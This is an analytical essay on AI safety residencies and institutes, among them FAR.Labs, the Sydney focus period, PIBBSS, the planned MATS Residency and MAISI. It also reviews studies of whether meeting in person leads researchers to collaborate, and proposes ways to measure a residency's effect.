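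FAR.Labs is primarily a coworking space, but it also runs a visiting programme. It opened in March 2023 and had about 30 members by that autumn, mostly from four organisations, according to *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space*, and it planned to grow to between 40 and 50. Members' fees paid for the everyday costs of the office, while grants were to pay for visitors, workshops and other programmes. The four-week limit on free visits fits this arrangement, since longer-term visitors use a desk and eat two meals a day much as members do.

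Four weeks is a short time for strangers to meet and start research together, but it can be enough for people who already have a project. FAR.AI's invitation to visitors mentions research collaborators who need somewhere to work on a specific project. Such visits serve much the same purpose as Princeton's summer scheme for existing collaborators, with far less paperwork. A visitor who finds a new colleague during the stay can continue the work by video call.

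### Lunch, talks and introductions

Constellation, Meridian and FAR.Labs don't give visitors a common question to work on, so they need other ways to start joint work. Constellation relies heavily on meals. In a typical case described in its 2025 call, a researcher talks about a project over lunch, someone else has an idea or offers to help, and the two are soon working on it together. According to a notice to doctoral students, reprinted in the CS@USC Newsletter's *[PhD] Berkeley AI Fellowship Opportunity* (2025), visitors can "organically strike up new collaborations". FAR.Labs also serves lunch and dinner every day, and MIRI fed participants in its 2016 colloquium series.

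Such a method needs time. Suppose a visitor has lunch three days a week with five people, drawn at random each time from 100. After one week she has eaten with about 14 of the hundred, after four weeks with about 46, and after three months with about 86. In practice, people sit with friends and colleagues, so the real numbers are lower, especially for visitors who know nobody when they arrive. In a small office, a visitor can meet nearly everyone within a few weeks.

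Much also has to happen between meeting someone over lunch and writing a paper with them. The visitor has to mention the right problem on the right day, the other person has to have time for it, and both have to remember the conversation. Meals are a good way to bring together people from different specialties who would not have looked each other up. For example, Saxena's work on insurance and Mallen's on what AI systems know would rarely appear at the same conference.

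Talks reach more people at once. Someone who hears a visitor speak for an hour knows what she works on and can approach her later with a specific question. Constellation hosts talks regularly, and FAR.Labs holds seminars and workshops and has a room for 50 people. But most research talks present nearly finished work, which leaves little for a newcomer to contribute. Meridian's feedback sessions may give newcomers more to contribute if visitors bring work they are still struggling with, as mathematicians do in the Newton Institute's open problem sessions.

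Introductions by staff depend less on chance. Constellation tells fellows that it will put them in touch with others in their field. If a fellow arrives to study AI and insurance, staff can introduce her to the two people in the building who have thought about liability. But staff need to know what everybody is doing, which becomes harder as the building fills up and a new cohort arrives every three months. Introductions within a field also tend to connect people who might have found each other anyway through papers or conferences. To start less likely collaborations, staff would have to introduce people from different fields and risk wasting an hour of their time.

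Whether a visit leads to joint work also depends on the visitor. In *Research update*, Rachum (2025) describes a month as an intern at CHAI, where he shared an office floor with 20 other interns. Each had a separate research direction, but many of them had teamed up. Rachum had worked alone for the previous three years and greatly enjoyed the company, but he didn't join a team because he likes to make all the decisions about his research himself.

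## New residencies and institutes, 2025 to 2026

Constellation and its neighbours invite individuals and leave them to find common questions. Some mathematics institutes, by contrast, already knew how to gather researchers around one subject, and have now chosen AI safety as that subject.

### A workshop in Berkeley and six weeks in Sydney

The Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing held a special year on large language models in 2024–25. In April 2025, it held the workshop "Safety-Guaranteed LLMs" with IVADO, an AI research consortium in Montreal.

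AI developers usually cannot guarantee that a model will behave safely. They mostly try it on many prompts and count the failures. If a model safely handles 10,000 prompts drawn at random from ordinary use, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about three in 10,000 such prompts. A model that answers ten million prompts a day could still fail 3,000 times a day, and the estimate does not cover people who choose prompts to make it fail. A proof would cover every prompt that met its assumptions. Cryptographers have long worked to this standard, which may be why the problem appeals to theoretical computer scientists.

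The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’* describes a thematic programme that ran from 3 November to 12 December 2025. Daniel Murfet of the University of Melbourne, Susan Wei and Geordie Williamson organised it. They thought that many mathematicians wanted to contribute to AI safety but had no clear way to do so. A primary aim was therefore to work out, with experts in AI development, which questions mathematicians should ask, whereas participants in a thematic programme usually arrive with such questions.

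Several sessions were interviews instead of lectures. Edmund Lau of the UK's AI Security Institute answered questions about the state of technical safety research, and Beba Cibralic, a researcher at the think tank RAND, did the same for AI policy. An interview suits people who are still looking for a problem, because they can ask what a government institute needs without sitting through an hour-long talk on its past work. Outsiders also gave lectures. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke about his team's work on understanding how neural networks work, and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser spoke about checking the output of language models.

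The Sydney institute lists 31 sessions, though the list has gaps. Thirteen took place in the first four weeks and twelve in the last week, so participants had a quiet month followed by something close to a conference. Vanessa Kosoy gave seven of the talks over nearly four weeks, on her mathematical theory of how intelligent agents learn and decide. A new theory may need that much time, and few workshops could give it to one speaker.

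Singular learning theory, the subject of several other talks, shows what a mathematician might contribute. A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training looks for values that make its error small. The theory measures how much room there is for good values. If V(ε) is the volume of parameter settings whose error is within ε of the lowest possible, then for small ε

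V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient, and m is a whole number that matters less than λ. When λ is smaller, the room shrinks more slowly as the required accuracy rises.

In a model with two parameters, a and b, each between −1 and 1, an error of a² + b² is small only if both parameters are close to zero. Settings with an error below 0.01 fill about 0.8% of all the possibilities, and settings with an error below 0.0001 fill about 0.008%. In this case λ is 1. If the error is a²b² instead, only one parameter has to be close to zero, the shares are 33% and 5.6%, and λ is ½. Specifying a setting with an error below 0.0001 then takes about 4 bits of information instead of 14. Lau presented a general result of this kind, in which λ controls how briefly one can describe a model's parameters.

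The hope for safety is that this geometry reflects the procedure a network has learned, so that people could study the procedure and perhaps constrain it. Will Troiani, another speaker, called this idea a key hypothesis. Simon Pepin Lehalleur pointed out on the last day that the theory does not by itself show how the structure behind the data appears in the geometry. Geometers who heard both talks could take away an open problem, which was much of what the organisers wanted.

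### Two years in Toronto

The Fields Institute in Toronto advertised a longer programme, a two-year postdoctoral fellowship. It planned the fellowship with Principles of Intelligence, an AI safety organisation formerly called PIBBSS. The fellows would work on the mathematical foundations of interpretability, the attempt to explain what a neural network computes and why.

Some of the suggested topics come from physics. Mean-field theory replaces the effects of many parts on one another with an average effect, which makes a large network easier to analyse. Renormalisation is a way to study how the description of a system changes as one zooms out and ignores fine detail. Another topic is data attribution, which means identifying the training examples that led a model to a particular output. The Fields Institute encourages applicants to interpret the list broadly, which gives them some freedom,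 but less than a Member at Princeton has.

Fellows would earn 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year. Their mentors would come from mathematics, Principles of Intelligence and two Toronto organisations, the Vector Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society. A physicist could therefore ask one mentor about physics and another whether the physics matters for safety. Fellows would also work in a building that many mathematicians visit.

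Two years is long enough to learn a second field and publish in it. But fellows have to leave their previous jobs, so the fellowship is more like an ordinary postdoctoral post than a visit. Selection was to begin in February 2026, but the posts depended on funding, and the advertisement does not show whether anyone has filled them.

### Six weeks to a funding proposal

PIBBSS and the applied mathematics group Iliad tried a much shorter residency for mathematicians and physicists. According to PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026*, it ran for six weeks, from 5 January to 13 February 2026, at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office for safety researchers. Participants worked full-time and in person, though exceptional applicants could ask to take part remotely. Mentors who had connected advanced mathematics with experiments on AI helped them explore possible approaches.

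PIBBSS wanted participants in the residency to win money from philanthropists afterwards, either to start new research groups or to support other projects. Meridian's week for proposal writers had a similar aim, but the PIBBSS residency gave participants five more weeks to find an idea worth proposing.

Winning a grant is a clear goal, and somebody outside the programme decides whether a participant has reached it. A researcher who leaves with a grant can keep working on the idea, while one who leaves with half a paper often cannot. But the goal may steer participants towards ideas they think funders will like. AI safety has few large philanthropic funders, so a participant whose idea they dislike has few other sources of funding.

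The timing also made it harder for lecturers to come than for doctoral students, postdocs and people between jobs. Applications closed on 2 November, nine weeks before the start, and the residency continued into the teaching term at many universities.

Iliad has since split the work between a course lasting a few weeks, which teaches mathematicians and physicists the field, and a three-month mentored fellowship, in which they do research. This order is probably better for newcomers. In six weeks, a topologist who had never worked on AI would have had to learn the subject, choose a question, get a preliminary result and write a convincing proposal. But Iliad no longer offers a residency in the strict sense, since a mentor now has more say in what the newcomer works on. People who already know the field and have a question need a different kind of program.

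### The MATS Residency

MATS announced its Residency in August 2026 and expects the first residents in early 2027. The programme therefore has no results yet, and everything known about it comes from MATS's own plans.

MATS will pay residents between $155,000 and $285,000 a year, depending on experience, seniority and the cost of living near their office. It will also provide health insurance, a pension scheme, a conference budget and up to $25,000 for relocation, which can cover a partner and children. The lowest salary is almost twice the most that a historian can receive for a year at Princeton, and about twice the rate for MATS's mentored fellowship. MATS told applicants that the fellowship pays $6,400 a month in winter 2027, in addition to housing, meals and travel.

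Even a mid-career engineer with a mortgage could consider a residency at these rates, but paying thirty residents for a full year would cost between $4.7 million and $8.6 million in salaries alone. Constellation avoids this cost by paying its visiting fellows no stipend.

MATS may admit thirty residents a year. If they stay fifteen months on average, halfway between the shortest and longest terms, nearly forty will eventually be in residence at any one time.

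### Three tracks

Applicants choose one of three tracks, which serve rather different people.

**Bridge** is for experienced people who are moving into AI safety, or who already work in it and want to change direction substantially. It lasts from 6 to 24 months. MATS welcomes experts in cybersecurity, epidemiology, liability law, labour economics and philosophy, among other fields. Professors can use it for a sabbatical of up to two years, and MATS may let some of them attend part-time. The track also takes recent PhDs who want an alternative to a postdoc, and former MATS fellows who currently cannot join an AI company, according to the MATS announcement. Bridge is not for people new to research.

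Suppose an epidemiologist wants to know whether methods for tracing outbreaks could show how a harmful instruction spreads among AI agents. She would write her own research plan. Her first twelve weeks would include an orientation week and then a "Translation Sprint", presumably a short period for applying what she knows to a safety problem. Later, a "Placement Desk" would look for openings and write referral letters. She may not need this help if she has a university post to return to, but her university should expect her to receive it.

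**Anchor** is for people who already do AI safety research and want to pursue a long project without becoming managers. MATS gives its length as one to two years, with a larger review after twelve months. The announcement calls it a two-year staff role and discourages anyone who wants a short commitment, so MATS evidently hopes that most residents will stay for both years. After the first twelve weeks, residents check in with a peer every two weeks. Over two years, that is more than forty conversations with another researcher, which a shy resident at Constellation might never have.

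**Incubation** is for people who want to found a new line of research, and perhaps an organisation to pursue it. Applicants must state what they would test in their first 90 days and what evidence would make them change course or stop. MATS also requires a plan for publication and for handling results that could be misused. After the first block, a workshop examines the project's funding.

The 90-day plan is a sensible requirement. Founders become attached to their ideas, and someone who wrote in October that a certain result would show the idea had failed will find it harder to explain that result away in April. But a plan written before the work starts may name the wrong tests, because nobody yet knows the difficulties of a new line of research.

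Founding teams can apply to Incubation together. Like the collaborators who come to Princeton in summer, they need time and resources more than introductions.

### Getting in

The first application window runs from 25 August to 31 October 2026. Applicants hear back by the end of November, the best have an interview or a paid work test in the first week of December, and MATS makes offers by the end of the year. Residents can therefore start about three months after the deadline, much sooner than at Princeton. This timing is hard on professors, because universities normally want to know by the autumn who will teach in January. Start dates are flexible, though, and there are three windows a year. An academic who applied in the next one, in March 2027, might be able to start that autumn.

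According to MATS's *Three intake windows. Rolling start dates*, the Residency team chooses residents, with help from the programme's advisers where appropriate. The selectors are therefore neither permanent professors nor outside organisers. They mainly consider how much the work could reduce catastrophic risk from AI, and they also look for foundational questions that take years to answer.

MATS is currently most interested in three areas: how to use AI systems for alignment research while people can still check the results; evaluations, governance and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use; and the behaviour of AI agents that act on their own and interact with one another. MATS tells applicants to propose whatever they think matters most, but sensible applicants will still favour these areas, so the residents may end up with more in common than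 they would under a completely open call.

Applicants to MATS send a CV of no more than two pages, one sample of their work, two references, a research or project plan and short written answers. They do not need a doctorate or any publications. If someone's best work is confidential, as it may be for an engineer at an AI company, referees can vouch for it. MATS can therefore find people whom Princeton's history school would exclude, but it has to judge work that no journal has reviewed, and sometimes work it cannot see.

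The form also asks what applicants would do if they did not get a place. This is a good question for a programme that wants to change what people do, because a funder gains little by paying for research that somebody else would have supported. But applicants can guess this, and they have an incentive to make their alternatives sound bleak.

The advisers come from the British and American governments' AI institutes, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere. They know the field and can tell a resident which ideas the companies have already tried. But an adviser might have to comment on a plan to expose weaknesses in their own employer's safety evaluations. A conflict-of-interest rule like the one at ICMS in Edinburgh would suit advisers whose employer has a stake in the research.

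### How independent is a resident?

A resident who stays for two years will have about eight progress reviews. Advisers cannot tell residents what to do. Staff have more influence because, according to MATS, their feedback after each review "informs the support and resources needed for the next research block". Residents get computing power according to need, with no fixed limit, so someone has to judge how much each resident needs.

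The twelve-week reviews matter little to a resident who works on paper, but one who wants to train hundreds of models depends on the staff's opinion at each review. That resident may choose an experiment that will look good by the next review over one that will take nine months. MATS wants questions that take "years, not weeks", so it will have to tolerate some unimpressive reviews. It seems to be aware of this, since it tells Anchor residents that it does not want an arbitrary writing schedule to distract them.

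On this schedule, Andrew Wiles would have had about thirty reviews before he announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and his place would have ended after two years. But most people without results after two years are not close to a major one, and many of them would be better off if someone had told them sooner. Reviews are also more useful in a young field, where even good researchers often disagree about which problems are worth solving.

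The attendance requirement may be the weaker part of the design. Residents have to spend only a third of their time in person, at any of the three MATS offices. If two residents use the same office and each comes in on a random third of working days, both will be there on average one day in nine. Two Constellation fellows who each come in three days a week will overlap on more than one day in three. Residents who prefer different offices may rarely meet.

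The low minimum makes the Residency possible for people who can't move, such as a parent whose partner has a job in another city. Residents can come in much more often, and free lunches and dinners give them a reason to. But under the present rule, a resident could spend eight months of a two-year stay in an office and still miss most of the other residents. MATS could improve this with a small change, by asking everyone to come to the same office for the same few weeks.

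After the residency, residents get four to eight weeks of further support and lasting access to the MATS community. For people who want something like a research institute, MATS lists six alternatives: Constellation's visiting fellowship, Iliad, CHAI, FAR.Labs, the London office where PIBBSS held its residency, and a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. All six are AI safety organisations, and the list includes no older institutes such as those in Princeton and Santa Fe.

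### The Mathematical AI Safety Institute

Jacob Tsimerman and Andrew Critch founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) in September 2026. Tsimerman is its scientific director, and Critch works at CHAI in Berkeley. MAISI's first full research semester is due to begin in January 2027, so the institute, like the MATS Residency, is still mostly a plan.

Tsimerman won his Fields Medal in July and soon announced that he would work at OpenAI. Journalists disagree about whether he took the job. Hemmadi (2026) writes in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* that he took leave from the University of Toronto to work on AI safety at the company. Jackson writes in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, an interview for the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, that he founded the institute instead. Either way, MAISI plans to work with OpenAI and other AI companies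 and safety organisations.

Tsimerman argues for the institute on the grounds that nobody yet has the right ideas for making a superintelligent AI safe, and that mathematicians are used to such problems. He had watched AI with growing concern for a decade, and in 2025 he co-wrote a paper on how AI could lead to the death of all or nearly all of humanity. In Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, he describes a neural network as a pile of numbers, and says one of the central problems is to extract from it what the network has learned and how it makes decisions. According to Hemmadi, the institute also hopes to develop methods for quantifying the risks.

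A theorem about a neural network may not apply to the networks in use, because they may not satisfy its assumptions. Companies also change their systems faster than mathematicians usually prove things. These are serious reasons to doubt the usefulness of any particular theorem, but they matter less for general ideas, such as a good definition of what it means for a network to pursue a goal, which could outlast several generations of models. Nobody can say yet whether mathematicians will find such ideas, but having 30 of them work on the question for a semester is a fairly modest way to start.

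### How the semester is meant to work

Hemmadi reports that MAISI plans to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to learn from and work with people who build the most advanced models. Jackson describes a broader group of dozens of theorists from mathematics, computer science, physics and other fields. Both accounts may be right if the plan has widened since September or if the 30 professors are only part of it.

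Newcomers will first need to catch up. The institute will hold seminars on existing work and separate seminars for new research, along with working groups and guest lectures. Tsimerman told Be Giant that he wants to bring people up to speed quickly and get the most out of existing theories. It makes sense to teach existing work first, as the Simons Institute did with its boot camps and the Newton Institute did with the summer school in its programme on movement. If the learning takes one month of a four-month semester, participants will have about three months for research, as much as Iliad's mentored fellows have and more than twice the length of the entire first PIBBSS residency.

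Neither Hemmadi nor Be Giant reports who will choose the participants, what they will be paid or whether they can return for another semester. If the two founders choose everyone themselves, they will have the same power as a Newton Institute organiser, but no scientific committee above them. Mathematicians who already know Tsimerman would then have an advantage, and many of them work on number theory or geometry.

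According to Be Giant, MAISI's founders will borrow approaches typical of a university mathematics department. The plan looks more like a semester at the Simons Institute or SLMath, since a department has students to teach and professors who stay for decades. Tsimerman had finished leading the special year in Princeton only a few months earlier. He may well have drawn on that experience of running a thematic programme, but he has acknowledged borrowing only from departments.

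MAISI announced on 8 September that its first semester would start in January, less than four months later. The Simons Institute allows at least fourteen months between proposal and programme. By the time of MAISI's announcement, many professors had already agreed to teach in the spring. The first participants will probably include people who were already on leave, people whose departments are unusually willing to release them, and people the founders had approached before the announcement. A later semester should be a fairer test of whom the institute can attract.

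Jackson reports that the first $10 million comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, and that the institute is still looking for more donors. Neither Canadian report includes a budget for MAISI, but MATS's pay rates allow a rough estimate. At those rates, paying 30 people for half a year would cost between $2.3 million and $4.3 million, so the grant would cover two to four semesters of salaries, excluding offices, housing and staff. The money would last longer if universities kept paying part of the salaries, as they do for many visitors elsewhere.

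A single early funder can let an institute start quickly, as John Reed's Citicorp money helped the Santa Fe Institute do, but it also puts the institute at risk if the funder changes its mind. MAISI has no parent university or company to fall back on, but this also gives it some independence from the AI companies it plans to work with.

### Publishing without referees

When speed matters, MAISI will skip peer review and publish in whatever form is quickest, such as lecture notes or blog posts. Tsimerman regards the work as a race against the growing abilities of AI systems. He told Be Giant that the institute has no interest in credit and would be "thrilled to be scooped" if someone else solved the problem before it opened.

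Mathematicians already post most papers online before a journal accepts them, so this is a smaller break with custom than it sounds. A referee can take a year over a long proof, and a result about current AI systems may be out of date by then. The homotopy type theory book benefited from similar openness.

But referees do catch mistakes, including the gap in Wiles's proof that his audience in Cambridge missed. An error in a safety argument could do more harm than an error in number theory if a company relied on the argument. MAISI could still publish quickly if it first asked two participants who had no part in a result to look for errors, which would take days or weeks instead of months. Critics outside the institute would then start from a version that had already been checked.

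Some results also warrant a delay before publication, because a better understanding of how networks learn could help people build more powerful networks as well as safer ones. MATS requires its Incubation residents to plan for this before they arrive. An institute that posts lecture notes online the same week has less time to notice that a result carries this risk.

The indifference to credit will hurt some people's careers more than others. A tenured professor can spend a semester on blog posts and return to the same job, but a postdoc who does so may have nothing to show a hiring committee that counts journal articles. The plan to invite faculty avoids much of this problem, but if MAISI also takes younger theorists, it will need to give them some record of what they did. Joint credit worked well enough for the homotopy type theory group, partly because the group's book became well known.

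## What is known about whether visits produce collaborations

Visiting-scholar institutes and AI safety residencies try to choose people who will do well, and many of those people would have found new co-authors wherever they spent the year. A long list of papers by past visitors is therefore weak evidence that the visits helped, though it is good evidence that the institute chooses well.

Suppose 200 researchers apply for 40 places. Fifty of them are sociable and productive, and will each start four new collaborations in the next two years whether or not they visit. The other 150 will each start one either way. The selectors choose 30 of the sociable researchers and 10 of the others. The visitors then start 3.25 new collaborations on average, and the rejected applicants about 1.4. The institute can truthfully report that its visitors start more than twice as many collaborations on average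 as the applicants it rejected, even though the visits had no effect.

Applicants also choose when to apply. Someone who has just finished a long project and wants new colleagues is more likely to apply for a visit, and also more likely to start something new if they stay home. Comparing visitors with equally distinguished people who did not apply would not correct for this difference.

Studies of neighbours have the same problem. *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2017) reports that laboratories in the same building on the Jussieu campus in Paris were once 2.75 times as likely to write papers together as laboratories in different buildings. But laboratories that wanted to work together may have asked for rooms near each other. To find out whether meeting causes joint work, researchers need cases where people met, or didn't, for reasons unrelated to their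 plans to work together.

### Ninety minutes, four days and a week

At Harvard Medical School in 2012, a random draw decided which researchers shared a room at an evening meeting. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017) describe the experiment in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*. They redesigned a competition for medical imaging grants so that anyone who wanted to apply had to attend one of three evening meetings. About 400 researchers came, and the draw assigned each to one of that evening's four rooms, with 28 to 43 people per room. Every participant had a poster with short answers to three questions about their idea. Half the people in a room stood by their posters for 45 minutes while the others walked around, and then they swapped.

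Applications were due in early March. Of the 6,702 pairs who shared a room, 19 applied together, or 0.28%. Of the 19,962 pairs who came on the same evening but were in different rooms, 33 applied together, or about 0.16%. Sharing a room raised a pair's chance of applying together by about 75%.

About 11 of the 19 pairs would probably have applied together anyway, so the result depends on about eight extra pairs from twelve rooms. It is borderline statistically significant, and the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Participants also had a strong incentive to find a partner, because nobody could apply alone and most grants were worth $50,000. Many joint applications never become joint papers.

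After the meetings, every participant received a booklet with the posters and contact details of everyone from all three evenings. Harvard also already had a searchable database of its researchers, so anyone could have looked up a partner from another room. If sharing a room still made a difference, giving residents a directory is a poor substitute for having them talk to each other.

*Lost in the Storm* (Campos, Leon and McQuillin, 2018) examines the cancellation of an academic conference. The American Political Science Association's four-day annual meeting was due to open in New Orleans on 30 August 2012, but the association cancelled it less than 48 hours beforehand because of Hurricane Isaac. The programme was already public, so the researchers could identify who had been due to attend. They compared these people's later papers with those of participants in the previous three years' meetings,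 and used a similar conference in the Midwest, held as usual that April, to account for other changes over time.

In the four years Campos and colleagues studied, about 16% of the participants in the two conferences later wrote something new with another participant. The cancellation reduced this share by about 2.4 percentage points, or roughly a sixth. A simpler calculation suggests that the hurricane prevented 76 pairs from working together. The loss was among people from different institutions, and there was no clear effect on colleagues who already worked in the same place. The list of participants includes co-authors who had never planned to travel, so the estimate may be too low. The hurricane also stopped the job interviews usually held alongside the meeting, but Campos and colleagues found no sign that this explained the result.

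Gordon Research Conferences resemble a very short residency. Between 80 and 150 scientists live together at a remote site for a week, attend the same talks, and have informal activities in the afternoons. Chai and Freeman's *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery* (2019) followed 1,254 people who had attended any of 15 of these conferences in biology between 1992 and 1995, and matched them with scientists who had not attended but had similar interests, experience and output.

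Chai and Freeman found that attending a conference increased collaboration with other participants by 9.4% among people who had never written with anyone else there, and by 19.5% among those who already had a co-author there. They found no significant effect when they analysed everyone together.

These people chose to attend, so the evidence is weaker than the evidence from Harvard or the hurricane. In a simpler analysis of the same data, the increase for people without earlier co-authors was about tenfold. Chai and Freeman got a much smaller increase, 9.4%, by replacing actual attendance with a prediction based on how far away people lived, how long they had been in research, and how similar their work was to that of other participants. This correction works only if these three factors affect collaboration through attendance alone. This is doubtful for career stage, since young scientists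 generally have more reason to look for co-authors. The size of the estimate therefore depends a great deal on how one corrects for selection.

### New neighbours in Paris

The removal of asbestos from the buildings at Jussieu forced laboratories to move in several waves from 1997 onwards, often with little notice and little say in where they went. Catalini used 39,527 papers published between 1980 and 2010 to study 383 pairs of laboratories that the moves brought into the same building and 248 pairs that the moves separated.

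Laboratories that became neighbours became about 3.5 times as likely to write papers together in a given year. The increase was about 1.5 percentage points, and only 0.4% of all pairs write together in any year. At that rate, a laboratory with ten new neighbours would publish with one more of them about once every seven years.

Catalini found no joint papers attributable to a move until at least two years after it. Some of that delay was time spent on experiments and publication, so the first useful conversations may have happened much earlier.

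Laboratories that moved apart did not collaborate significantly less afterwards, although this estimate is imprecise. Catalini concludes that finding a partner is a bigger obstacle for researchers than working at a distance with someone they already know. But the separated laboratories gradually came to cite different literature, so they may have been missing each other's new ideas.

The moves were not random, and a powerful laboratory may sometimes have got the rooms it wanted. But if laboratories had arranged to move next to partners they were already starting to work with, joint papers would probably have begun to increase before the moves. Catalini found no such increase.

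### Different partners or more work?

A programme could start many collaborations between its visitors without increasing the total amount of joint work they do, because they may spend less time working with their existing co-authors.

Some evidence suggests that meetings affect whom researchers work with more than how much they collaborate. Campos and colleagues found that the cancelled meeting had no detectable effect on political scientists' total number of papers or new co-authors. Those who missed it may have found partners elsewhere. Chai and Freeman estimate that attending a Gordon conference raised scientists' total collaborations by 2.1%, which is not significantly different from zero. During the moves at Jussieu, laboratories wrote a larger share of their papers with neighbours, but joint work with laboratories farther away fell by more. One conference is a small part of a career,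 so these studies could easily miss a modest increase in total output.

Meeting in person may also help researchers find better partners. Pairs who had planned to attend the cancelled meeting later published in journals ranked, on average, five places lower than those of pairs whose conference took place. At Jussieu, laboratories that wrote papers together were 1.36 times as likely to produce one in the most-cited quarter once they were in the same building. Catalini also found signs of more papers at the low end of the citation range, perhaps because working with a neighbour is so easy that people pursue weaker ideas too.

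Findings differ on whether meetings mainly help people in the same specialty. At Harvard, 11 of the 19 pairs from the same room worked in the same clinical area, compared with 9 of the 33 pairs from different rooms. The conference's cancellation mainly prevented co-authorships between political scientists who worked on the same theme. At Jussieu, by contrast, the increase came mostly from laboratories whose earlier papers had few keywords or references in common.

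The length of contact might explain the difference. Two cancer specialists can recognise a shared interest in ninety minutes, but a chemist may need to share a lunchroom with a physicist for a year before either has a useful question for the other. This is a guess, because the result for dissimilar laboratories is only weakly significant. Sharing a building also doesn't always lead to collaboration across disciplines, since co-authors at the Santa Fe Institute still grouped mainly by discipline.

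### From days to months

None of these four studies is about a visiting-scholar institute. The mathematicians' testimonials, the Newton Institute's programme reports and the story of the univalent foundations book don't compare visitors with similar people who stayed at home. A residency of three or six months falls between a four-day conference and a permanent move to an adjacent corridor, so estimates of its effect have to draw on evidence from both.

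Researchers often fail to notice good partners nearby, and this is the finding most likely to apply to residencies. The Harvard participants worked in related hospitals a few miles apart, yet some still seem to have needed an organised evening to find each other. A visitor from another continent who knows almost nobody in the building probably has more to gain from introductions than they did.

The size of the effect is harder to apply to residencies. Sharing a room at Harvard raised each pair's chance of applying together by about 0.12 percentage points. If a resident met 100 people and each meeting had the same effect, about one resident in eight would gain an extra collaborator. The real figure could be much higher, because residents see the same people for months. It could also be lower, because they don't need a partner to qualify for money. A MATS resident has a salary and a research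 plan from the start, and can spend the whole stay working alone.

Repeated contact probably helps. *The Effect of Temporary Colocation on Knowledge Flows* examines scientists who served together on committees that review grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health. Pairs cited each other more for up to ten years after serving together, and the increase was larger for pairs who had met more often. Citing someone takes much less effort than writing a paper with them, but the result suggests that scientists use a colleague's work more as they get to know them better.

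Visitors can also get repeated contact by returning. Every summer from 2013 to 2017, the biophysicist Michael Rosen ran a project at the Marine Biological Laboratory in Woods Hole, Massachusetts, to find out how scientists can best organise joint research. His university, UT Southwestern, credits the collaborations with at least a dozen journal articles and says the experience helped define a new area of research. The format is promising, but it is unclear how many articles the same scientists would have written without Woods Hole.

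Staff can influence who meets whom during a stay. Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues conclude in *Catalyzing collaborations* (2021) that the interactions organisers prescribe at a conference determine which teams form. One of them, Daniel Abrams, says in Research Corporation for Science Advancement's *Virtual vs. In-Person Conferences?* (2025) that the group next wants to learn how facilitators affect who speaks in group discussions and who ends up collaborating. The answer could help residencies that rely on lunches and staff introductions.

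The delay at Jussieu is discouraging for short stays, since a three-month Constellation fellow will leave long before two years have passed. The finding about separated laboratories is more encouraging, because it suggests that a collaboration can survive a departure. But those laboratories had probably been neighbours for years, and two people who have known each other for only a few months have less to keep them together.

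### What MATS counts

MATS reports that it has helped more than 630 researchers, who have co-authored over 220 papers with more than 19,000 citations. Its announcement of the Residency gives 215 papers and 17,000 citations. The Residency has not started yet, so it contributed nothing to these totals. Most of the alumni came through mentored fellowships.

A joint paper with the mentor is a normal result of such a fellowship. These papers are some evidence that mentoring works, but much weaker evidence about whether thirty independent residents, spread over three offices, will find one another and start working together.

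The totals work out at about one paper for every three researchers, but more than a third of the researchers may have published, because a paper by several alumni counts only once. The papers average about 86 citations each, though a few could account for most of the total, as citations are usually distributed very unevenly. MATS also doesn't separate papers that began in its programme from those that alumni wrote later in other jobs.

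MATS gives these figures without a comparison group. It had selected the fellows because they seemed promising, and some fellows would have written papers on AI safety without the programme. It may well have made a large difference to the others, particularly those from fields with no connection to AI, but the totals do not measure that difference.

MATS alumni have also co-founded organisations, including Apollo Research, Resolution and Theorem Labs. Two fellows meeting at MATS and then founding an organisation together would be a better example of the programme starting a collaboration than a paper written with an assigned mentor. MATS could ask all alumni founders where they met their co-founders and whether they would have met otherwise. People are not very reliable judges of what would otherwise have happened to them, but their answers would be easy to collect.

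### A fairer comparison

Chai and Freeman first planned to compare scientists who attended a conference with others who had been accepted but did not go. The conference manager's privacy concerns made this impossible. A residency can avoid the problem by asking on its application form for permission to follow applicants' later work. It can then compare those it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected.

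Suppose MATS has ten places in one intake and ranks its forty best applicants. The first and the fortieth probably differ a good deal, but the tenth and the eleventh hardly differ, and another interviewer might have reversed their order. If, over many intakes, the five people just above the cutoff gain more new co-authors than the five just below it, the residency is the most likely reason. Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

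MATS would need to record a final ranking before making offers, and to list each applicant's existing co-authors. Two years later, someone who does not know which applicants got places would search for their new papers and count the co-authors who were not on the list, both in total and only those who had worked at a MATS office during the stay. If residents have more new co-authors from the MATS office than other applicants do, but not more in total, the residency has probably changed whom they work with and not how many new partners they find.

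Some AI papers have dozens of authors, most of whom barely know one another. One such paper could give a resident forty new co-authors and distort the comparison, so the count should exclude papers with more than, say, ten authors.

A single intake would be far too small. The number of people needed on each side of the line is roughly

n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the number of new co-authors varies from person to person, and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. With this many people, a study has about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. If σ is 3 and δ is 1.5, n is 64. MATS has three intakes a year, so five people on each side of the line would give it 15 a year, and it would need more than four years of intakes. Three programmes of the same size could reach 64 in about a year and a half if they pooled their results.

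A lottery would be better still when staff cannot choose between, say, ten applicants for the last five places. The two groups would then differ only by chance, as they did at Harvard, so the interviewers' judgment could not explain any later difference between them. Some applicants would dislike losing a place in a lottery, but a decision between equally good candidates is already partly a matter of luck.

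Some rejected applicants will go to Constellation or another programme. The comparison would then measure how much better MATS is than their next choice, which is what a funder choosing between programmes should want to know. Other applicants will do work they cannot publish, so both groups should also be able to report joint projects confidentially.

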